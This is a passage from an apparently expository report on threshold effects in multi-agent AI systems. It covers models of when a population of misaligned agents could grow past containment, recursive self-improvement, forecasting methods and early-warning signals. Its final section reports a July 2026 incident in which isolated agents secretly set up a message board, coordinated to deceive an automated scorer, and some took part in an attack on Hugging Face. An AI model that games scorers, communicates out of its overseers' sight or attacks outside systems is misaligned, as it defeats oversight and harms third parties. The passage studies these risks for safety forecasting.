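Testing how coupling affects accuracy requires questions with known answers. Researchers could keep the model, the temperature and the number of agents fixed, and vary how prominently each agent sees the others' answers. They would estimate coupling and bias for every question and check whether accuracy changes abruptly at the critical coupling. Many questions should be ones that most agents initially get wrong, because if most questions were easy, almost any increase in agreement would look like an increase in capability.

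## Can gradual capability still produce a sudden outcome?

In the experiments so far, researchers set the number of agents in each group. If a group instead gains members when it succeeds, size and capability each increase the other. A capability that improves slowly and smoothly with size can then lead to an abrupt outcome, in which groups below a certain size die out and groups above it keep growing.

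Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model this feedback to ask when a population of misaligned agents (those pursuing goals their developers did not intend) would stay contained. They call their model a toy theory and say it can't show whether any existing population is close to taking off.

### When a critical size exists

The model divides time into intervals. In each one, the population loses a fixed fraction μ of its members and tries to add new ones. If every member makes its own attempt, which succeeds with probability q and then adds κ members on average, the expected change in one interval is

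N(κq − μ).

A population grows only if its agents' ability exceeds a threshold. The population's size N doesn't affect this threshold, because it multiplies gains and losses equally. With κ = 1 and μ = 20%, a population of ten or 10,000 agents grows if they succeed 21% of the time and shrinks if they succeed 19% of the time.

Now let all N members work on one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N) and adds κN members. The expected change becomes

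N(κp(N) − μ).

The population still needs a success rate of μ/κ, or 20% in the example, but a larger population may now reach that rate when a smaller one would not. If p(N) rises from below 20% to above it, however slowly, the size at which it passes 20% is a critical size.

Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed* defines a weak Allee effect as one in which growth per animal also rises with population size but stays positive even in the sparsest populations, so there is no critical size.

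In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) produced the strong form with yeast that breaks down sucrose just outside the cell membrane. About 99% of the resulting sugar drifts away to other cells, so cells grow slowly in a sparse culture and fast in a dense one. The researchers diluted the cultures daily, and each one either collapsed or quickly approached a stable size, depending on how many cells it started with.

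### Calculating the critical size

Crawley and Tanaka derive p(N) from a search in which each further level of depth solves a constant share of the remaining cases but multiplies the work required. If the members' useful work grows in proportion to their number, the success rate is

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β).

Here p_ref is the success rate at a reference size N_ref, and β is the *collaboration gain*. Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to the required rate, p_crit = μ/κ, gives the critical size:

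N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β).

In the paper's worked case, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the number of agents removes 2.4% of the remaining failures, so success rises to 12% with 32 agents, 14% with 64, 16% with 128 and 18% with 256. It passes 20% at about 463 agents, with no kink or jump in the curve. The table shows the expected size of two populations that start on either side of 463 agents, with κ = 1 and μ = 20%.

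| Intervals elapsed | Starting with 430 agents | Starting with 500 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 430 | 500 |
| 50 | 340 | 630 |
| 100 | 130 | 1,600 |
| 150 | 2 | 52,000 |

A small initial difference decides the outcome but takes a long time to become noticeable. The larger population grows by only 0.2% in the first interval, so an observer could easily mistake it for a stable one.

A slightly better model can also make a shrinking population grow. If it raises the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 11%, the critical size falls from 463 to about 336, and a population of 400 that was dying out begins to grow. Gradual returns like those Zhan and colleagues measured on software are therefore compatible with a sudden change in outcome.

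### How far the estimate can move

With β at 0.035, the exponent 1/β is about 29, so a small error in any input changes the result greatly.

| Change to the worked case | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| β is 0.069 | 88 |
| β is 0.025 | 1,780 |
| 16 agents succeed 12% of the time | 244 |
| 16 agents succeed 8% of the time | 868 |
| The population needs a 15% success rate | 82 |
| The population needs a 25% success rate | 2,930 |

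The two alternative values of β are the highest and lowest that Crawley and Tanaka fitted to results on SEC-Bench Pro, a software security benchmark. Each fit uses three data points, which are GPT-5.6 Sol's scores with one, four and 16 agents. OpenAI published no margins of error for these scores. On a web-search benchmark, the fitted values ranged from 0.113 to 0.328, which would put the critical size between 23 and 45.

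Neither benchmark tests whether a population can add members, and Crawley and Tanaka use the fits only to check that the data don't contradict their formula. They also count a controller and its subagents as a single member if they act as one system, so a benchmark score for 16 cooperating agents may describe a population with only one member.

### When extra members contribute less

The formula assumes that useful work is proportional to the number of members. Crawley and Tanaka also examine three less favourable cases and keep the other values from their worked case.

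| How useful work changes with size | Range in which the population grows | β required for any growth |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to N | Above 463 | Any positive value |
| In proportion to N^0.72 | Above 1,714 | Any positive value |
| Levels off, on a scale of 1,500 agents | Above 550 | Above 0.0259 |
| Peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | Between 761 and 2,610 | Above 0.0332 |

When work grows sublinearly with the number of agents, the critical size is larger if β comes from the theory of the search. If researchers fit β directly to success rates, it already reflects any wasted effort, so correcting for that waste again would count it twice.

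Saturation can remove the critical size. At β = 0.025, the lowest value in the security fits, a population whose work levels off in this way would shrink whatever its size.

Congestion adds an upper limit, so a growing population would settle at about 2,610. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* describes the same pattern in yeast, whose growth per cell is negative at both low and high densities. The upper limit applies only if agents cannot avoid congestion. If surplus agents can sit idle or form separate groups, total work levels off instead of falling.

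### Gains, losses and luck

The assumption that each success adds members in proportion to the population matters more than the slow rise in the success rate. Between 16 and 463 agents, the success rate doubles, while the number of members added per success grows 29-fold. Crawley and Tanaka justify this assumption with cases in which one success opens an opportunity that every member can use at once. If the number added per success started at the same value at 16 agents but grew as N^0.9, it would rise by 87% with each doubling of the population. Gains would then never cover more than about three quarters of the losses, and the population would shrink at every size.

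Losses that rise slightly with size, perhaps because a larger population is easier to detect, have the same effect. If the share of members lost per interval rose from 20% with 16 agents to 21% with 32, and kept rising by a twentieth with each doubling, there would be no critical size. Ecologists have to allow for similar offsets. *Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves* points out that one component of growth, such as survival, can improve with numbers without making the whole population grow faster.

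The share of members lost could also fall as a population grows, which would favour large populations. *Pushed beyond the brink* (Roth and Schreiber, 2014) cites a field study of oaks in which insects destroyed up to 90% of the acorns in small crops but as little as 30% in large ones. Similarly, defenders may be able to remove only a limited number of agents at a time. If they can remove 50 per interval and each agent adds 0.1 agents on average in that time, a population above 500 grows and a smaller one shrinks. This critical size exists even if the agents don't collaborate.

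The equations also describe only expected numbers, whereas a joint attempt succeeds or fails for everyone at once. With κ = 1 and μ = 20%, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure by 0.8. At a 20% success rate, the expected size stays constant, but a typical run of five intervals contains one success and four failures, which together shrink the population by 26%.

Roth and Schreiber prove that when growth fluctuates randomly, long-run survival depends on the geometric mean of growth instead of the ordinary average. By that standard, the population in the example needs a success rate of 27.5%, and the critical size rises from 463 to about 7,800. If gains and losses come in smaller steps, with κ = 0.1 and μ = 2%, the critical size rises only to about 615.

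Chance also makes the threshold less sharp. Roth and Schreiber show that if fluctuations are large enough and nothing limits growth, a population of any starting size may either die out or grow without bound. A critical size then marks a change in the odds, and some small populations will grow past it by chance.

### The feedback from AI research to better AI

AI development may contain a similar loop, in which better models speed up the research that produces the next models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed.

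Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They measure how algorithmic efficiency responds to research effort, how research effort responds to AI capability, and how AI capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. (Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a model needs less training computation to reach a given level.) Progress accelerates if the product is above one and slows if it is below one.

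Cunningham and colleagues put the first elasticity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The product therefore exceeds one only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, by spreading a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey over a 16-point rise since early 2025. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a twofold gain would give only 4% per point.

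They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent return would be 19% per point, above the threshold.

The threshold here applies to the strength of the loop rather than the level of capability. If the three elasticities stay constant, no level of capability is critical, just as no population size is critical when agents make independent attempts. A critical level exists if the loop strengthens as models improve and the product of the elasticities eventually passes one.

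The loop can also weaken again. Cunningham and colleagues expect *growth spurts*, in which AI speeds up some parts of model development until the other parts hold back progress. For example, software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold of one. It adds that a system passes the threshold smoothly, so a loop that has just become self-sustaining may be hard to distinguish from ordinary acceleration. The same is true of the population of 500 agents in the earlier example.

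### Raising the number of agents in steps

Crawley and Tanaka propose *population pacing*. Developers would increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments, measure the success rate at each size, estimate the critical size and keep deployments below it. They would repeat the estimate for every new generation of models, because more capable agents lower the critical size.

This requires success rates at several group sizes on tasks relevant to population growth. OpenAI's published security results stop at 16 agents, while it ran about 10,000 at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. In the worked case, even if the formula is right, 1,000 attempts with 16 agents and 1,000 with 64 would leave the critical size uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, at one standard error. Another 1,000 attempts with 256 agents would reduce that factor to about 1.6.

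Developers would also need to estimate κ and μ and check whether either changes with size, since a small departure from proportional gains or constant losses can remove the threshold. Both quantities depend partly on conditions outside the laboratory, such as how quickly defenders find and shut down unauthorised agents, so better defences can raise the critical size without any change to the agents. If the share lost per interval reached κ, no population could grow.

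## Predicting when a network crosses a threshold

The best way to predict when a network of agents will reach a given level of capability depends on which view is correct. If growth is gradual, forecasters can fit a curve to the scores of small groups and extend it. If networks have thresholds, they have to estimate how far the network is from the critical value. If jumps come from the metric, they need a continuous measure that starts to change before the main score does.

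### Extending a fitted curve

The numbers in this example are invented. One agent succeeds at a task about 10% of the time, four agents succeed 15% of the time and 16 agents 20%. An operator wants to know how many agents it would take to reach 40%. Three simple formulas fit the scores:

- a straight line in the logarithm of N: success = 10% + 2.5 points × log₂ N
- a power law in the failure rate: failure = 90% × N^(−0.0425)
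- a logistic curve in the logarithm of N: odds of success = (1/9) × N^0.292

Each time the group doubles in size, the straight line rises by 2.5 points, the power law cuts the remaining failures by 2.9%, and the logistic curve raises the odds of success by 22%.

| Agents | Straight line | Power law | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 15% | 15% | 14% |
| 16 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
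| 64 | 25% | 25% | 27% |
| 256 | 30% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,024 | 35% | 33% | 46% |
| Agents needed for 40% | about 4,100 | about 14,000 | about 460 |

All three formulas match the known scores to within one point, and none has a jump or a kink. Yet their estimates of the group size needed to reach 40% differ by up to a factor of about 30. If the operator starts with 16 agents and doubles the group every six months, it reaches 40% after 2.4 years on the logistic curve, 4 years on the straight line and 4.9 years on the power law. The crossing date can therefore be very uncertain even when capability grows smoothly.

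The straight line and the power law stay close together over a wide range of sizes because the line is a first approximation to the power law. Crawley and Tanaka's estimate of a critical population size depends on this kind of extrapolation. They cite several results that rise roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic axis. In one, from the UK AI Security Institute, agents completed more steps of simulated cyberattacks as they used more tokens. These results support a logarithmic curve over the range tested, but the logistic curve in the example also looks almost straight over the first three sizes.

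Sampling error adds to the problem. With 100 attempts at each of the three sizes, the straight line's forecast for 1,024 agents has a standard error of about 11 points, as large as the gap between the line and the logistic curve. The line would reach 40% at about 400 agents if the true slope were one standard error steeper than the fitted one, and at about 4 million if it were one standard error shallower.

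Testing one larger group makes it much easier to tell the formulas apart. Even if the first three scores were exact, separating the straight line from the logistic curve by two standard errors would take about 1,450 attempts with 64 agents, 230 with 256 or 80 with 1,024. If the cost of each attempt is proportional to the number of agents, testing 256 is cheapest. Separating the straight line from the power law at that size would take about 6,800 attempts, but their predictions for larger groups also differ less.

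A curve fitted to results from groups of up to 16 agents cannot rule out a threshold at 200, because the extrapolation holds only if whatever produced the gains in small groups continues to do so in large ones.

### Estimating the distance to a critical value

On the threshold view, a forecaster should identify the quantity that has a critical value, measure it, and estimate how fast it is changing. In a random network, a large connected group appears when agents average one useful link each. Suppose agents average 1.2 contacts each, that average grows by 10% a month, and between half and three quarters of contacts carry useful work. The network then has 0.6 to 0.9 useful links per agent and will pass the critical value in one to five months. Most of that uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of contacts are useful, which a forecaster can't learn by counting contacts.

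*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) tested whether measurements on single agents can predict a group's critical value. Groups of 32 agents judged claims from a collection about climate change. Each agent could read messages from only some of the 31 others, and the study examined how the number it read affected whether the group settled on the right answer.

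Fukushima first put 31,824 separate queries to the model Llama 3.1 8B, varying how many right and wrong messages it saw. Its answers fitted the formula

log-odds of the right answer = c + θs + β₁r + β₂w,

where r and w are the numbers of right and wrong messages, s is 1 if the agent already held the right answer and 0 otherwise, and c depends on the wording of the claim. The weights β₁ and β₂ get weaker as the agent reads more messages. If a share x of the group is right, each message an agent reads is right with probability x, so the formula gives the expected share that will be right in the next round.

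Repeating this calculation shows where the group will settle. The group often has two possible end states, one mostly right and one mostly wrong, with a tipping point between them. As agents read fewer messages, the tipping point moves towards the mostly wrong state, and at a critical number of messages the two meet and that state disappears. Fukushima calculated that the mostly wrong state would disappear when agents read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of their 31 possible sources, and registered the prediction before running any groups.

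The prediction failed. In 1,414 group runs, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point, and only 28% to 45% of the time when three quarters of the agents started out correct. Fukushima traced the failure to the wording of the claims, which made agents lean one way before they read any messages. The claims in the group runs made agents lean further towards the wrong answer than the average claim in the calibration did. When Fukushima put the lean each claim produced into the formula, the same message weights reproduced the results.

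That repair came after the fact, but the method did better on a second model, Qwen3 8B. Tipping points appeared where Fukushima had calculated them, and a calibration on eight claims matched the outcome in 15 of 16 conditions. A critical value may therefore be predictable from single agents if the forecaster measures them on the actual tasks. The prompt also matters, because Fukushima had chosen calibration claims on which Llama leaned only slightly when asked directly, but it leaned much more strongly once the prompt also included a persona and messages.

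A forecaster also has to work out what level of success the critical value corresponds to. In the searches Zheng and colleagues studied, success becomes likely only well above the critical degree.

### Finding a measure that moves early

On the measurement view, a score that stays at zero for a long time discards information. If a group fails all 50 attempts at a 20-step task, the score doesn't show whether it usually fails at the second step or the nineteenth, but the share of steps that succeed does. By the earlier formula for chains of hand-offs, the group will finish 40% of its tasks when each step succeeds 95.5% of the time. A forecaster can therefore extrapolate the per-step success rate to that level before the group has finished any tasks.

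The conversion is inaccurate if failures are not independent. An early change in a metric can also be misleading, as it was with the Brier score in Du and colleagues' exam tests.

Before relying on a continuous measure, the forecaster should therefore use it to predict the full-task score of a group larger than any tested so far, and then run that group. For example, a measure passes this test if it accurately predicts the score at 64 agents from results with up to 16, provided the forecaster chose it before seeing the score at 64.

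### Signs of an approaching transition

Researchers may be able to use early-warning signals to forecast when a system will cross a threshold, even if they don't know the critical value. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the idea in 2009, with examples from lakes, the climate and epileptic seizures. Near many kinds of threshold, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which physicists call *critical slowing down*. The effects of successive disturbances then overlap, so the system's state varies more over time and each state more closely resembles the one just before it.

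The earlier model of agents choosing between options A and B shows why. Suppose there is no bias and all the agents update at once. If chance produces a small majority, the next round multiplies it by about J, the coupling between agents. When J is below 1, the majority fades, but more slowly as J approaches 1. In a large group, the variance of the majority grows in proportion to 1/(1 − J²).

| Coupling (J) | Rounds for a small majority to halve | Variance compared with no coupling |
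|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 times |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 times |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 times |

An observer who didn't know J could still see the recovery slow down. The correlation between one round and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals J in this example and approaches one at the threshold.

A network's current connections can warn that a threshold is near, without a record of how they changed over time. *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks* (Goltsev and Dorogovtsev, 2026) proposes choosing random nodes as "observers" and using the connections around them to calculate a susceptibility, which rises strongly as the network approaches the point where a giant connected group appears or disappears. A simpler, related measure is the average size of the connected group that a randomly chosen agent belongs to. In a large random network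 with an average of c links per agent, this size is 1/(1 − c) below the threshold, or two agents at c = 0.5, five at 0.8 and ten at 0.9. A monitor could estimate it from a sample of agents without mapping the whole network.

### Conditions, false alarms and misses

These signals work best when conditions change slowly, the system has a stable state to return to, and many small disturbances show how it recovers. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) distinguishes transitions that happen because a stable state disappears from those caused by random noise or by conditions changing too fast. Slower recovery is a sign that a stable state is disappearing. A random shock can push a system out of a state that is still stable, possibly without warning.

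A network of agents can easily change too fast for anyone to observe it just below the threshold. If two groups of agents adopt a common protocol overnight and go from 0.8 links per agent to 1.6, nobody can observe the network at 0.9 or 0.95. A new orchestrator can have the same effect. The critical population size in Crawley and Tanaka's model poses a different problem, because a population just below it shrinks towards zero and has no stable size to recover to.

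False alarms occur because recovery can also slow down before a smooth change. In the model of agents choosing between A and B, a slight bias (h = 0.1) removes the phase transition. The autocorrelation still rises from 0.48 to 0.68 as J rises from 0.5 to 0.85, then falls as the group moves smoothly towards a larger majority. Someone who saw only the rise might wrongly predict a sudden shift. The susceptibility peaks in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* could be misread in the same way, since the paper attributes none of them to a true critical point.

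Detecting the signal also takes a lot of data. Distinguishing an autocorrelation of 0.8 from one of 0.9 by about two standard errors takes around 200 rounds at each setting. The communities that El and colleagues simulated exchanged messages for only eight rounds. Researchers can run many copies of a group instead of one long simulation, changing a few agents' answers in each copy and timing the recovery.

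Results from nature are mixed. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. But according to *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), the same kind of signal gave beekeepers no usable warning that a honey bee colony would collapse.

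### Tests of early warnings on agent groups

Only one study seems to have tested for critical slowing down in a community of language-model agents, and it concerns survival instead of success at a task. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated communities that began with 25 GPT-4o agents. The agents worked in three factories, shared information and could give one another resources or attack one another. Agents that couldn't cover their daily consumption were removed. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken particular values, such as benevolence, in some or all of the agents.

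Communities without benevolence quickly collapsed. When Zhang and colleagues varied the share of agents with weakened benevolence, survival changed abruptly at around 25%. When they varied the share with a stronger desire for power, the change came at around 75%. They tested only five shares (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%), so a steep but smooth change would look much the same as a jump. In an appendix, they also looked for slowing down and found only small differences in autocorrelation. This is weak evidence either way, and it doesn't show whether slowing down would precede a jump in what a group can do.

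### A test that separates the explanations

A better forecast needs experiments that change one thing at a time. To measure the effect of size, researchers would test groups of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 agents, with the same number of links per agent in every group large enough to allow it. To measure the effect of communication, they could fix the group at 64 agents and vary the links per agent from 0 to 63. They would keep the model, tools and task the same, and repeat both experiments with a fixed total number of tokens.

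Researchers can start with widely spaced network sizes, but should then add sizes wherever the score rises fast. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) takes this approach with single agents on long tasks, varying task difficulty in fine steps to find where performance collapses. It finds that the boundary differs between models. The paper uses "phase transition" only as a practical label, because its tests do not show what would happen in an unlimited system.

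Ten runs average 50% if each passes half the tests, but also if five pass every test and five pass none. The second pattern suggests that groups of agents end up in one of two states, which extrapolating from the average would hide. Researchers should publish every run's score, both with partial credit and with credit only for complete solutions. If only the complete-solution score jumps, the metric is the likely cause. If the partial-credit score also jumps, and does so more sharply in larger groups, a threshold is more plausible.

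Researchers should include some tasks that no single agent can do because the necessary information, skills or access rights are spread across the group. As one control, they should give a single agent only its own share of the information but the whole group's token budget. If that agent succeeds, the task does not need a group. As a second control, they should give a single agent all the information and compare its performance with the group's, which would show how much the group loses by dividing the information. They should also vary how many agents hold each piece, because a connectivity threshold matters most when few agents do.

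Experimenters should also set the starting conditions themselves. Fukushima re-examined El and colleagues' data, in which groups that started with more correct agents seemed more likely to end up right. Differences between questions accounted for 50% to 99.5% of the variation in starting accuracy, so the apparent tipping point mostly reflected how easy the questions were.

Large groups account for most of the cost. If every size gets the same number of runs, the 1,024-agent groups use three times as many agents as all the smaller groups combined. Researchers can save money by testing the sizes in order and publishing a forecast before each step, then stopping if the forecasts remain accurate or adding runs where one is wrong. Accurate forecasts at every step up to 256 agents would be much better evidence that nothing changes at 1,024 than a curve that fits old scores, though they would not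 be proof.

### Links that nobody planned

All these methods assume that the forecaster knows how many agents can communicate. That assumption failed during an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but some found they could leave messages for one another through a shared software service. About 1,200 agents eventually posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

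The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they began looking for ways to deceive the automated scorer. They shared findings, divided up the work and assigned jobs to one another on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to a single coordinating agent. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances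 of success but gave the others useful information. A lone agent could not have benefited from these experiments, because its run would have been over.

By 13 July, when the period under investigation ended, the agents had not found a general way to deceive the scorer, and METR couldn't determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Much of the effort went into evading a check that OpenAI had not implemented. Agents had wrongly inferred from a published paper that the check existed, and they passed this belief on to newcomers through the board, along with their discoveries. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and warns that their analysis may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was.

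On 11 July, during the incident, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's systems. This shows how fast a discovery can redirect a connected group, but it is not evidence that capability jumps at a critical size. Nobody ran the same tasks with connected groups of 12, 120 and 1,200 agents, and the number of agents, their discoveries and their level of access all changed together.

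Ordinary pooling could produce much the same result without a threshold. Suppose each agent has a 0.2% chance of making a certain discovery. If 1,200 agents share everything, each of them ends up with the discovery 91% of the time. Connecting the agents produces a large and immediate gain, although the chance of a discovery rises smoothly with the number connected. If a project needs five such discoveries, the rise is steep but still a crossover. The chance that a connected group makes all five is 0.04% with 120 agents, 17% with 600 and 62% with 1,200.

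The main lesson for forecasters is that the intended number of links can be very different from the actual number. In the invented example at the start of this section, an operator who believed its agents were isolated would expect each to succeed 10% of the time. If 1,200 of them connected and worked together on the task, their success rate would be between 33% and 47% under the three formulas. The operator would see a jump, even though the success rate rises smoothly with group size, because it had assumed the wrong group size.

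A safety forecast should therefore consider all the agents that could find a way to communicate, as well as those that are supposed to. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July by replacing the shared service with a fresh copy. Agents in the new test were communicating again within about 20 hours of its start. One agent set up the main board later that evening, and 53 agents had posted on it after three hours and 76 after six. Operators who track which agents read and write to shared services could notice such growth while the group is still small. The earlier board came to light indirectly, after the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July and prompted a security investigation.
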